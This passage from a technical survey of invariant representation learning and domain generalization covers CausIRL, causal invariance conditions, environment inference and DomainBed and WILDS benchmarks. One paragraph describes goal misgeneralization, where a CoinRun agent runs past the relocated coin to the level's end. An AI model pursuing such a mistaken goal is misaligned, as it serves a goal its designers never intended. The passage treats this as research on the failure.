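With two environments, this equals (q₁ − q'₁)² times the squared MMD between them. In the example with shares of 73% and 22%, the factor (q₁ − q'₁)² is about 0.26. Its average over cuts at uniformly random points is about 0.20.

With more environments and batches of equal size, the average penalty over random cuts is still proportional to the sum of the squared distances over all pairs, because the differences q_i − q'_i always sum to zero and the random cuts treat every environment alike. For ten environments, the average penalty is about 6% of the mean squared distance between pairs.

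Apart from sampling error, CausIRL with squared MMD therefore has the same average objective as pairwise matching with a smaller λ. Its penalty is softer only in this sense, because both penalties are zero for exactly the same features. With λ tuned separately for each method, any remaining difference in accuracy has to come from sampling error and the extra randomness in each step, which can affect the solution that training reaches.

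The equivalence does not hold for CORAL, because the covariance of a mixture depends partly on the distance between its components' means. Comparing pools can therefore reveal a shift in the means that comparing the covariances of separate environments would miss, although the signal is weak.

### The synthetic test

Chevalley and colleagues tested the method on data from a small version of their graph. Y and D are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and there are three factors:

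- G₁ = Y + noise
- G₂ = 2Y + 2D + noise
- G₃ = D + noise

The noise terms are independent standard Gaussians. G₁ depends only on the label, while G₂ and G₃ are style variables. A good representation should predict Y and contain no information about D.

At λ = 10, a classifier trained to predict the environment from the features was right only 50% of the time, so the features no longer revealed the environment. But accuracy in predicting the label fell to 54.2%, barely better than guessing. The paper attributes this loss to a correlation between Y and D, but its equations make the two independent, so in a large sample there is no correlation to cause the loss. A smaller sample can show some correlation by chance, but with 1,000 examples its typical size is only about 0.03.

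The equations also show how much accuracy invariance should cost. The calculation here is not in the paper, and it assumes that the network can recover the three factors from its input. G₁ does not depend on D, and predicting 1 when G₁ exceeds 0.5 is right 69.1% of the time. The style variables contain further information about the label, which becomes usable once the effect of D cancels:

G₂ − 2G₃ = 2Y + (noise of G₂) − 2 × (noise of G₃).

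This combination has no trace of D. Its noise has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and is independent of the noise in G₁. Weighting each signal by its mean difference between the classes divided by its variance gives the score

G₁ + 0.4(G₂ − 2G₃).

The score is 1.8 higher on average when Y = 1, and its variance is also 1.8. With a threshold of 0.9, it predicts the label correctly 74.9% of the time. The table compares these rules with the best linear discriminant, the standard linear method for separating two classes. The discriminant can use information about D, and its score is approximately G₁ + 1.11G₂ − 0.44G₃. The last column gives the accuracy in a hypothetical new environment with D = 3.

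| Rule | Label accuracy, D = 0 or 1 | Accuracy in guessing D from the score | Label accuracy, D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ alone | 69.1% | 50% | 69.1% |
| G₁ and G₂ − 2G₃ | 74.9% | 50% | 74.9% |
| Linear discriminant | 81.2% | 63% | 51.7% |

The invariant rule is about six percentage points less accurate than the discriminant on the training environments, but far more accurate when D = 3. At that value, the discriminant assigns label 1 to nearly every example because the larger D raises its score.

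The fall to 54.2% therefore comes from the training, not from the constraint. The invariant rule has zero penalty at any λ, and with well-chosen probabilities its cross-entropy is about 0.51, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. So a procedure that found the minimum of the objective would not return nearly useless features. Even a network that failed to learn the cancellation could have kept G₁.

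Sampling error is one possible reason for the failure. Without a correction, MMD computed from finite samples is positive on average even when the distributions match. For two pools of 64 examples whose average similarity is 0.5, it averages about 0.016. At λ = 10 that adds 0.16 to the objective, almost as much as the 0.18 gained by predicting the label. A network can avoid this penalty by giving all examples nearly identical features. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because a network could also shrink its features and enlarge the classifier's weights to compensate. A strong penalty may also dominate early in training, as can happen with IRMv1.

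### Predicting income without revealing sex

The same objective can be used in fairness research, where D is a protected attribute instead of an environment. Chevalley and colleagues used the Adult dataset of United States census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year without revealing the person's sex. They then tested whether a separate classifier, the adversary, could predict sex from the learned features.

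The features predicted income with 85.0% accuracy. Ordinary classifiers with no fairness constraint reach roughly 85% on these data, so the method lost little or no accuracy. Always predicting the lower income category is right about 76% of the time. The adversary guessed the sex correctly 69.8% of the time, only 2.8 points better than the 67.0% it would get by always guessing male, the majority sex. Guessing the sex from the original records is much easier, since one column includes entries such as "husband" and "wife".

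The adversary's accuracy is a coarse measure, however, because it can stay at the majority rate even when the features contain information about sex. About 30% of the men in the data and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. A representation consisting only of the true income category would therefore contain information about sex, since about 85% of the high earners are men, compared with 61% of the others. But men are the majority in both groups, so the adversary's best guess is always male, and its accuracy stays at 67%.

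These differences in income also violate the assumption that Y and D are independent, but the effect on accuracy is limited here. Predicting high income for the same share of men and women makes some errors unavoidable, which limits accuracy to about 94%, well above the 85% that the method achieved.

Both sexes also appear in the training data. The experiment tests whether CausIRL can remove information about a known attribute while keeping the information needed for prediction, and on these data CausIRL largely does. It does not test whether the features remain invariant for a value of D absent from training.

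### Later uses and criticisms

Wang and Veitch's analysis applies to all methods that match P(Φ), including CausIRL, though they do not single it out. They study features that would stay the same if only the spurious factors, such as the lighting in the retina photographs, changed. They prove that such features have a constant P(Φ|Y) in an anticausal problem. A constant P(Φ) follows from a different causal structure, in which a hidden factor affects both the label and the spurious factors while the features keep the same distribution. Enforcing the wrong condition can make a model depend more on the spurious factors.

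The graph of Chevalley and colleagues is anticausal, so this result favours matching within each class. The two accounts agree if Y and D are independent, because P(Φ) is constant whenever P(Φ|Y) and P(Y) are. Conditional matching is then stricter and rejects, for example, the colour in Colored MNIST. Wang and Veitch cite experiments by Tachet des Combes and colleagues in which conditional matching consistently outperformed plain matching, and attribute this to the anticausal structure of the benchmarks.

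*Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) includes CausIRL with MMD and with CORAL among its baselines. Its own method uses a variational autoencoder to infer hidden factors such as colour, then selects training batches in which these factors are balanced across labels. On Colored MNIST, balancing improved CORAL by 15.1% and ERM by 8.6%. These gains are plausible because balancing removes the association between colour and label, whereas matching alone cannot exclude colour. The paper recommends balancing for problems with many classes or environments, preferably combined with distribution matching.

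CausIRL is also now a standard entry in comparisons of many methods. In *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) include both versions among 30 algorithms for classifying microscope images of tissue. Their three datasets differ in whether they satisfy the graph's assumptions. CAMELYON17 contains lymph node images from Dutch medical centres. Tumour and normal images are equally common at every centre, and the centres differ mainly in colour and texture. MIDOG22 tests the recognition of dividing cells in human and dog tumours. Its domains vary in label frequencies, in the appearance of the classes and in how annotators label the cells.

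Across all 7,560 runs in the comparison, self-supervised pretraining and stain augmentation consistently outperformed the other methods. Stain augmentation separates an image into its chemical stains, changes them at random and recombines them, without changing the tissue structure or the label. Like CausIRL, it simulates a change of environment, but it acts directly on a style variable instead of mixing images from different laboratories. It can therefore produce stains that occur in none of the training laboratories.

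Wang and Veitch prove that ideal augmentation of this kind works for every causal structure they consider. The transformations must cover all the values of the spurious factors and leave everything else unchanged, and training must force Φ to give the same output for all versions of an input. Simply adding the altered images to the training data is enough only if no part of the input depends on the label and the spurious factors jointly. In practice, someone has to know which factors are spurious. Changing colours is usually harmless in tissue images but can make a bird look like a different species.

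## What each kind of invariance assumes about the target

Every invariance method relies on assumptions about the target variable Y and the test environment. Two methods with different assumptions can treat the same feature differently, and the training data aren't always enough to tell which method is right.

### One dataset, three tests

In Colored MNIST, half of the digits are red in every environment, so P(colour) is constant and a method that matches P(Φ) allows colour as a feature. P(colour|Y) and P(Y|colour) both change across environments, so conditional matching and IRM exclude colour, while all three methods allow shape.

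Shape passes them all only because the digits and labels have the same frequencies in every environment. There are two simple ways to change this in the second environment:

- More large digits: 80% of the images show a digit from 5 to 9. The label still follows from the digit, with a 25% chance of a flip.
- More labels equal to 1: 80% of the labels are 1. Each label then produces an image, whose digit comes from the matching half of the digits 75% of the time.

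In the table, shape is 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and colour is 1 for red. Each cell gives the probability in the first and second training environments.

| Version and feature | P(feature = 1) | P(feature = 1 given Y = 1) | P(Y = 1 given feature = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, colour | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Original, shape | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| More large digits, shape | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.75, 0.92 | 0.75, 0.75 |
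| More labels equal to 1, shape | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 0.92 |

When the digits change, only IRM still accepts shape. When the labels change, only conditional matching does. Plain matching rejects shape in both cases.

We cannot tell from the original dataset which test is right. Its program computes the label from the digit, but Wang and Veitch describe the problem as anticausal. Both accounts imply the same data when the frequencies are equal, and they differ only when the frequencies change.

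Wang and Veitch tested this with two binary inputs in place of shape and colour. Colour did not match the label in 5% to 20% of examples in the four training environments, and in 90% of examples in the test environment. The share of one class ranged from 10% to 90% across the training environments. They compared IRMv1 with a variant, g-IRM, that first weights each example by P₀(Y)/P_e(Y), where P₀ is a fixed reference distribution, so that the labels have the same frequencies in every environment. The accuracies below are calculated from the model outputs listed in the paper.

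| What changes between environments | IRMv1, test accuracy | g-IRM, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label frequencies (label causes shape) | 42.5% | 75% |
| Shape frequencies (shape causes label) | 75% | 50% |

Shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy. IRMv1 kept using colour in the first problem, and g-IRM gave every input a probability of 50% in the second.

The Colored MNIST table shows that reweighting to balance the labels can help or hurt, depending on why they are unbalanced. If 80% of the labels are 1, weights of 0.625 for label 1 and 2.5 for label 0 restore the balance, and P(Y = 1 given shape = 1) falls from 0.92 back to 0.75. If instead the labels are unbalanced because 80% of the digits are large, balancing them lowers this probability from 0.75 to 0.62. This makes the stable relation between shape and label unstable, which can lead IRM to reject shape.

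According to Wang and Veitch, people who use IRM routinely rebalance the labels and often don't document it. Rebalancing amounts to assuming that the label causes the features, even when the aim is only to handle rare classes.

### Which causal structure implies which invariance

Wang and Veitch generalize this result with a model of how environments differ. Hidden spurious factors Z, such as the lighting in a photograph, affect the input but not the label. A hidden variable U is a common cause of Z and Y, and only its distribution changes between environments:

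P_e(X, Y) = ∫ P₀(X, Y, Z | U) P_e(U) dZ dU.

P₀ is the same everywhere, so all the causal relationships are stable, but the strength of the association between Z and Y varies. Features that would stay the same if only Z changed are "counterfactually invariant".

Nobody can check this condition directly, because Z is unknown and each photograph exists in only one version. But it implies a condition on the observed data, and the causal structure determines which one. Wang and Veitch prove that three families of structures cover every case their model allows.

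| Structure | Example | Constant for an invariant Φ | Prediction in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | A disease changes a retinal photograph | P(Φ given Y) | Reliable if label frequencies change little |
| Confounded outcome | A review's text and a hidden factor both affect whether readers find it helpful | P(Φ) | No guarantee |
| Confounded descendant | Medical tests measure both causes and effects of a disease | P(Y given Φ) | The same classifier is optimal everywhere |

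The last column gives a separate result. In the anticausal case, a new environment can change the risk only through the label frequencies. For example, if no class becomes more than three times as common, the risk can at most triple. In the confounded-descendant case, the invariant features are the direct causes of Y, and the result is the one ICP and IRM are designed to achieve.

The confounded-outcome case is the least favourable. Suppose half of book reviews and half of electronics reviews are thorough. Readers call 90% of thorough book reviews helpful and 50% of other book reviews, compared with 60% and 20% for electronics. Thoroughness has the same distribution in both environments, so it satisfies plain matching. But a model trained on books will overestimate the probability that an electronics review is called helpful by 30 percentage points, whether or not the review is thorough.

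Wang and Veitch suggest that an invariant predictor can exist in this case if the text and the hidden factor have additive effects. The effects in the example are additive, since thoroughness adds 40 points in both environments, but the best predictions still differ. The predictions would match if the overall share of helpful reviews were also the same. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) makes this a condition by limiting its guarantees to comparisons between environments with equal label frequencies.

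That paper also shows that the appropriate invariance depends on the source of the spurious correlation as well as the direction of cause and effect. The source can be a hidden common cause, or it can be selection, where the label and the spurious factor are unrelated in the world but jointly influence which examples enter the dataset.

For example, suppose half of all reviews are thorough, 75% of thorough reviews and 25% of other reviews are helpful, and tone is independent of both thoroughness and helpfulness. A website keeps every upbeat review that readers found helpful and every gloomy one they found unhelpful, but only a quarter of the rest. In this archive, 65% of the upbeat reviews are thorough, compared with 35% of the gloomy ones, so a method that matches P(Φ) across tones would reject thoroughness as a feature. Among the helpful reviews, however, 75% are thorough whatever their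 tone, so conditional matching would accept it. If the correlation between tone and helpfulness came from a hidden common cause that did not affect thoroughness, rather than from selection, plain matching would be correct, even though the text causes the label in both cases.

The two papers also assume different data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* requires a record of the spurious factor itself, here the tone. Wang and Veitch require only a record of which environment each example came from, which is much easier to collect but gives less information about what to ignore.

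Both analyses give only necessary conditions, so a feature that passes the right test may still depend on a spurious factor. An ideal feature can also fail a test that assumes the wrong causal structure, so researchers have to know the structure before choosing a method. The structure may be easy to identify when a disease alters a photograph. It is harder to identify in hospital records, where some entries are causes of the diagnosis, some are effects and some reflect which patients the hospital admits.

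### The assumptions side by side

The table compares the main methods. The second column gives the relation that must be the same in the training and test environments, and the fourth shows whether the test environment may contain feature values that never occur in training.

| Method | Stable relation | Label frequencies | New feature values | Environment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICP | Distribution of Y given its causes | May change with the causes | Allowed if the linear relation continues | Required |
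| IRM | Mean of Y given Φ | May change with Φ | Allowed if the classifier's form still holds | Required |
| V-REx | Mean of Y given Φ, with equal risks | May change if the risks stay equal | Allowed if the classifier's form still holds | Required |
| Matching P(Φ), including CausIRL | Distribution of Φ, and also P(Y given Φ) | Must stay fixed | Excluded by the assumption | Required |
| Matching P(Φ given Y) | Distribution of Φ for each label | May change | Excluded by the assumption | Required |
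| g-IRM | Mean of Y given Φ after rebalancing | May change | Allowed if the classifier's form still holds | Required |

The fixed label frequencies that plain matching needs are an assumption that Chevalley and colleagues make only "for now".

Among the methods for causal problems, IRM tolerates the widest range of changes to Y, because it allows the variance of the noise in Y to change within a finite range. Arjovsky and colleagues add that this limit is unnecessary if each environment's risk is measured against its own baseline. For example, if the noise variance in a hospital is 15, the lowest squared error that the causes allow there is 15, and subtracting a baseline of 15 would reduce it to zero.

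Conditional matching assumes that each class has the same mixture of subtypes in every domain. This is a strong assumption, although conditional matching looks less demanding than plain matching in the table. If one hospital sees mostly early tumours and another mostly late ones, P(Φ|Y) will differ between them for any feature that records tumour size, even if the label frequencies and the biology are the same.

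### When the mechanism of Y changes

Neither ICP nor IRM applies if the effect of a cause on Y changes between environments. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, show that prediction may still be possible if Y has an effect among the measured variables. Their example is

- Y ← aX₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ ← Y + X₁ + noise,

where a differs between environments, and X₁, X₂ and both noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1. The best prediction from all three variables is

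½(a − 1)X₁ + ½X₂ + ½X₃.

Its first coefficient depends on a, which nobody knows in the test environment. But a also affects X₃, through Y. The regression of X₃ on X₁ and X₂ gives

M = (1 + a)X₁ + X₂,

and unlabelled data are enough to fit it, because Y does not appear. Substituting M into the best prediction removes a:

½M − X₁ + ½X₃.

These coefficients are the same in every environment. Du and Xiang call this an invariant matching property and prove that two training environments are enough to identify the coefficients if M differs between them.

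As a check, suppose a is 1 in one training environment, 3 in the other, and −2 in the test environment. The table gives the expected squared error with unlimited data.

| Rule | Average training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Causes only, 2X₁ + X₂ | 2.00 | 17.00 |
| Pooled least squares, ⅓X₂ + ⅔X₃ | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Invariant matching | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule that uses only the causes is by far the worst here, because it depends on the relation that changes. X₃ is an effect of Y, so it carries information about the new mechanism.

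The method instead assumes that Y has an effect among the inputs and that the equation for this effect is stable. Without such an effect, a change in a would not alter the inputs' distribution, so unlabelled data could not reveal the change. Suppose now that the effect's equation does change, so that the test environment has a = 0 and X₃ equals Y − X₁ plus noise. The inputs then have the same distribution as with a = −2 and the original equation, so the method makes the same predictions, but its squared error is 4.5 instead of 0.5. Du and Xiang therefore require at least one effect of Y that no intervention changes, and this effect must not be downstream of another effect that does change.

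If the variance of the noise in Y changes, the problem is smaller. The weight of ½ on X₃ is then wrong, because it depends on how noisy Y is compared with X₃. But the regression on unlabelled data still recovers a, so M − X₁ gives the correct prediction from the causes, aX₁ + X₂.

Several relations of this kind can exist at once. Here, a regression of X₂ on X₁ and X₃ also leads to a rule with fixed coefficients, but that rule fails if the distribution of X₂ changes. The algorithm looks for such relations by trying different variables and subsets, so, like ICP, it requires a lot of computation when there are many variables.

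The earlier paper *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) justifies relying on invariant parameters by assuming that a parameter that has stayed the same across a diverse set of training environments will probably stay the same in a new one. This is the usual assumption behind invariance, applied to the effects of Y instead of its causes. The method also needs unlabelled inputs from the test environment, which makes it a form of domain adaptation.

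### When nobody recorded the environments

Many datasets are pooled collections with no record of where each example came from. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed in 2021, tries to reconstruct useful environments in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary reference model on the pooled data.
2. Divide the examples into two groups so that the reference model's IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
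3. Train an invariant predictor with these groups as its environments.

Colored MNIST shows why this can work. Suppose the reference model relies on colour, which agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training data. The most revealing division puts the examples where colour agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. The derivatives that enter the penalty are about −0.26 and 1.47, compared with 0.087 and −0.087 for the original environments. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups, because its errors are unrelated to those of colour. This division therefore provides stronger evidence against colour than the original environments do.

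The result depends on the reference model making the expected mistake of relying on colour. If it relied on shape instead, the same procedure would split the examples by whether shape agrees with the label. Colour would then agree with the label 85% of the time in both groups, and IRM would keep colour and discard shape. This could happen if the labels were less noisy, making shape the better predictor.

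No cleverer division can solve the problem in general. In 2022 Lin, Zhu, Tan and Cui proved an impossibility result in the paper that introduced ZIN, a method for learning invariance without known environments. A small example is enough to see the reason. Two binary features each agree with the label 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. There are two possible explanations:

- Feature A agrees 80% of the time everywhere, while feature B agrees 90% of the time in one hidden environment and 70% in another.
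- Feature B agrees 80% of the time everywhere, while feature A agrees 90% of the time in one hidden environment and 70% in another.

If the hidden environments are equally large, both explanations produce identical pooled data. The correct answer is A under the first explanation and B under the second, but any method that uses only the pooled data must give the same answer under both, so it is wrong under one of them even with unlimited data.

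ZIN avoids this by using extra information about each example, such as its date or location, to infer the environments. The relation between each spurious feature and the label must change with this extra variable, while the relation between the invariant features and the label must stay the same. A date would be suitable if feature B became less reliable over the years while A did not. The label itself would be unsuitable, because dividing the data by label leaves only one class in each group, so no feature can help predict the label within a group.

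The second condition again concerns the mechanism of Y, so a method that uses extra information still needs the causal assumption. The extra information only lets the method infer the environments when they are not recorded.

### When the worst case is too strict

A guarantee for every possible environment can cost a lot of accuracy in the environments that usually occur. Quantile risk minimization, from *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) by Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, treats the training and test environments as draws from one population. For a chosen share α, it minimizes the smallest number t for which

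P(R^e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α,

where the probability is over environments. With α = 0.9, for example, t is a level of risk that the predictor stays within in 90% of environments. As α approaches 1, the goal approaches the worst case.

Suppose that colour gives the wrong label 10% to 20% of the time in nine environments out of ten, and 90% of the time in the tenth. Shape gives the wrong label 25% of the time in every environment. At α = 0.9, colour's risk is at most 20%, so the method selects colour. At α = 0.95, colour's risk is 90%, so the method selects shape. α sets how often a failure is acceptable, which is easier to discuss than the weight of a gradient penalty.

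Dwork and colleagues also assume randomly drawn environments, but they fix an acceptable error and ask how often the predictor will exceed it. Quantile risk minimization instead sets how often the error may exceed a threshold, then minimizes that threshold. Both approaches need enough training environments to include rare ones. With ten training environments in the example, there is about a 35% chance that none of them reverses the colours. Minimizing the observed risk at any quantile α would then favour colour.

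Eastwood and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting a smooth distribution to the observed risks, which allows some extrapolation beyond the largest one, but the result depends on the shape of the fitted tail. If colour's error rate is between 10% and 20% in every observed environment, those rates are no evidence of an environment where it is 90%.

Wang and Veitch class this method with those that assume the test environments are not too different from the training ones, and they regard it as complementary to learning an invariant representation. The assumption is reasonable for a new hospital in the same country, chosen much as the others were. It is less reasonable when a change affects all hospitals at once, such as a new scanner or a revised definition of the disease, because the test environment is then no longer drawn from the old population.

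### A spurious feature that never fails in training

The hardest case is a spurious feature that agrees with the label in every training example. Suppose a version of Colored MNIST has no label noise, so shape determines the label, and all digits from 5 to 9 are red and all digits from 0 to 4 are green. Colour and shape then have the same joint distribution with the label in every environment.

An invariance penalty can only compare distributions, risks or gradients in the training data. These are all the same for colour and shape, so the penalty cannot reject colour without also rejecting shape. Adding environments does not help unless at least one contains examples in which the two features disagree. Reweighting and inferred environments fail because the training data has no such examples. The information bottleneck cannot choose between the features either if both labels are equally common,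 because each feature then has an entropy of one bit. If shape were noisy and colour were not, every method in the table of assumptions would favour colour.

The training data don't define the task here, because they fit four rules based on shape and colour that differ only on images absent from training.

| Rule | Red, 5–9 | Green, 0–4 | Red, 0–4 | Green, 5–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
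| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both features are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if either feature is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

DivDis ("diversify and disambiguate"), which Lee, Yao and Finn introduced in 2022, learns several candidate rules and chooses among them using information beyond the training data. It first trains one network with several output layers, or heads. All the heads must fit the training labels, but their predictions on unlabelled test data should be as close to statistically independent as possible. A person then supplies a little more information, such as labels for a few test examples, to choose among the heads.

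Suppose the four kinds of image in the table are equally common in the unlabelled data. The shape and colour rules disagree on half of the images, and their predictions are independent. The last two rules in the table also disagree on half of the images, but their predictions share about 0.12 bits of information, because whenever the first outputs 1, so does the second. Every other pair shares about 0.31 bits. Choosing the pair with independent predictions therefore selects shape and colour, whereas choosing the pair that disagrees most often would leave a tie. A single correct label for a red 3 then decides between shape and colour, with a label of 0 showing that shape is right.

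This approach replaces the assumption of invariance with three others:

- The unlabelled data must contain examples that break the correlation.
- One of the heads must have learned the intended rule.
- Someone must be able to recognize that rule, from labels or by inspecting where the heads disagree.

Independence can also be the wrong target. Suppose only 10% of the unlabelled images mix the features, with equal numbers of red 2s and green 7s. The shape and colour rules agree on the other 90% and share about 0.53 bits of information, so the penalty on shared information is far from zero even for the correct pair of heads. A flexible network could reduce the penalty by making the heads disagree on the unlabelled red 7s and green 2s too, using some irrelevant detail that distinguishes these images from the training images.

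ACE, a method from 2025, addresses this with selective disagreement. It trains a set of classifiers that fit the training data and encourages them to make confident, different predictions on only part of the unlabelled data, while allowing them to agree on the rest. This suits a test environment in which most examples still follow the old pattern, but it requires a rough estimate of how many do not. The classifiers have to disagree where they should agree if the estimate is too high, and may not fully separate the two features if it is too low.

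The literature on complete correlations links this case to goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with the video game CoinRun. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often avoided the obstacles, passed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

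"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in every training level, just as shape and colour gave the same label to every training image. The agent still played well in the new levels, so a general loss of ability did not cause the failure. Neither more levels of the original kind nor a penalty for differences between them would have helped. Levels with the coin in a new place would separate the two goals even without a reward signal, because two reward models that both fit the training levels could make different predictions there. A person would still have to say which goal was intended.

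## What the benchmarks show

Benchmarks test invariance methods by keeping one environment out of training and measuring accuracy on it. Until 2020 the results were hard to compare, because researchers used different datasets, networks and amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, introduced a common test bed called DomainBed and found that no method clearly outperformed ordinary training (ERM). Researchers still disagree about whether the methods or the datasets explain this result.

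### Equal conditions for every method

DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Chevalley and colleagues, who later used it to test CausIRL, list their sizes.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 70,000 | 2 | Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time |
| Rotated MNIST | 70,000 | 10 | Six angles, from 0° to 75° |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Four collections of photographs |
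| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches |
| Office-Home | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
| Terra Incognita | 24,788 | 10 | Four camera-trap locations |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | Six styles, including photographs, paintings and quick drawings |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn for testing and trained a model on the others. For every method and test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, which meant training 45,900 networks. On the five datasets that don't use MNIST digits, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a pretrained 50-layer image network, and varied the training images with random crops, flips and colour changes.

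ERM trained this way beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method, and on Office-Home 67.5% against 65.5%. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS had used the smaller ResNet-18, so some of the published gains over ERM may have come from comparing against a weak version of it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that the other methods might also improve with a larger network and better tuning. But when they tested nine methods under the same conditions, none averaged more than one point above ERM. With settings chosen on data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, CORAL 67.2% and IRM 66.0%.

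### Choosing a model without test data

Every method has settings to choose, such as the penalty weight λ. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher picks the settings that do best on validation data resembling the test data. In domain generalization there are no such data, so DomainBed compares three rules:

- **Training-environment validation.** Set aside a fifth of the data from each training environment and pick the model that is most accurate on the pooled remainder. This assumes that the test environment resembles the training environments.
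- **Held-out training environment.** Leave out each training environment in turn, train on the others, and pick the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted environments. Then retrain on all of them. This assumes that all environments come from one population.
- **Test-environment validation.** Pick the model that is most accurate on a sample from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, but it indicates how much room there is for improvement. They allow one look at the test data for each of the 20 combinations of settings.

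The choice matters most on Colored MNIST. The table gives the average accuracy over its three test environments, as Chevalley and colleagues report it.

| Rule for choosing settings | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CausIRL with MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 51.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| Held-out training environment | 36.7% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| Test-environment validation | 57.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% | 63.7% |

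Depending on the rule, IRM either beats ERM by ten points or does not beat it. The 2020 version of DomainBed gave IRM slightly different scores (51.8%, 36.3% and 70.2%) but the same pattern.

The first row is about what we would expect if models use colour whenever it looks useful in training. Colour misleads a model only when the environment with reversed colours is the test environment. If that environment is in the training data, colour agrees with the label in about half of the pooled images, so ERM relies on shape, which is right 75% of the time. Accuracy would then be about 75%, 75% and 10% on the three test environments, an average of 53%, and nearly every method in the comparison scores close to this. Even if IRM finds the shape rule at some value of λ when the reversed environment is held out, validation on the training environments favours the colour rule, which is 85% accurate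 there, compared with 75% for shape.

The second rule fails for a different reason. One of the three environments is reserved for the test, so leaving out another means training on just one, and an invariance penalty has no other environment to compare it with. If the omitted environment has the opposite colours, a model that has learned colour does worse than guessing on it, so the rule tends to select settings with which the model learns almost nothing. Accuracies of 50%, 50% and 10% would average 36.7%, which is ERM's score. IRM's score of 40.3% has a standard error of 4.2 points, so it is not clearly different from ERM's.

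The third row is less favourable to IRM than it seems. If IRM reached 75% accuracy in each of the two easier test environments, its average implies only about 53% with reversed colours; if it reached 72%, the average implies about 59%. The same calculation gives ERM about 23% to 29%. So IRM did reduce its reliance on colour, but it needed the test data to do so, and its accuracy with reversed colours was not far above guessing.

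Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing settings requires an assumption about the test environment, as invariance does. The two assumptions can conflict, as in the first row of the table.

### CausIRL on the seven datasets

Chevalley and colleagues consider the held-out rule closest to their own assumptions. The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets under each rule, and accuracy on DomainNet alone under the held-out rule.

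| Method | Training-environment validation | Held-out training environment | Test-environment validation | DomainNet, held-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 40.6% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% | 41.1% |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 67.3% | 64.9% | 69.4% | 41.8% |
| MMD | 63.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% | 23.4% |
| CausIRL with MMD | 66.2% | 64.1% | 69.2% | 38.9% |

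Comparing random mixtures instead of pairs makes almost no difference with CORAL. CausIRL with CORAL has the highest average of the 16 methods under the oracle rule, but leads plain CORAL by only 0.2 points. Under the held-out rule, Chevalley and colleagues consider only its 0.7-point lead on DomainNet statistically significant.

With MMD, the average gain over seven datasets under the held-out rule is 3.4 points. About two thirds of this comes from DomainNet, where accuracy rises by 15.5 points, and another fifth comes from Office-Home. The average gain on the other five datasets is 0.6 points.

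The DomainNet gain also depends on an unusually weak baseline. MMD's score of 23.4% has a standard error of 9.5 points over three repetitions, so its accuracy must have varied widely. Training probably failed in at least one repetition. In the 2020 version of DomainBed, MMD scored 39.3% on DomainNet under the same rule, slightly more than CausIRL with MMD later scored. The two versions are not identical, and ERM's average also changed, from 63.8% to 63.2%. But MMD's earlier score makes it unlikely that matching pairs of environments is inherently unsuited to DomainNet.

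A weaker penalty could explain why CausIRL avoided the problem. For squared MMD, comparing random mixtures has the same effect on average as comparing pairs with a smaller λ. With DomainNet's five training environments, CausIRL's average penalty is roughly a tenth of the mean distance between pairs. If both methods draw λ from the same range, CausIRL in effect searches a range about ten times lower, where the penalty is less likely to overwhelm the label loss. Pairwise MMD might then do just as well with smaller values of λ, which could be tested by changing only the search range.

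DomainNet also accounts for most of IRM's deficit relative to ERM. IRM scores 7.1 points lower on that dataset, which contributes one point of the 1.2-point difference between their averages.

### Hospitals, laboratories and oil wells

WILDS, a 2021 benchmark, uses distribution shifts that occur in practice. Chevalley and colleagues tested their method on two of its datasets. In Camelyon17, a model has to recognize tumour tissue in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. In RxRx1, it has to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, although conditions differ between experimental batches.

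| Method | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3% ± 6.4 | 29.9% ± 0.4 |
| IRM | 64.2% ± 8.1 | 9.9% ± 1.4 |
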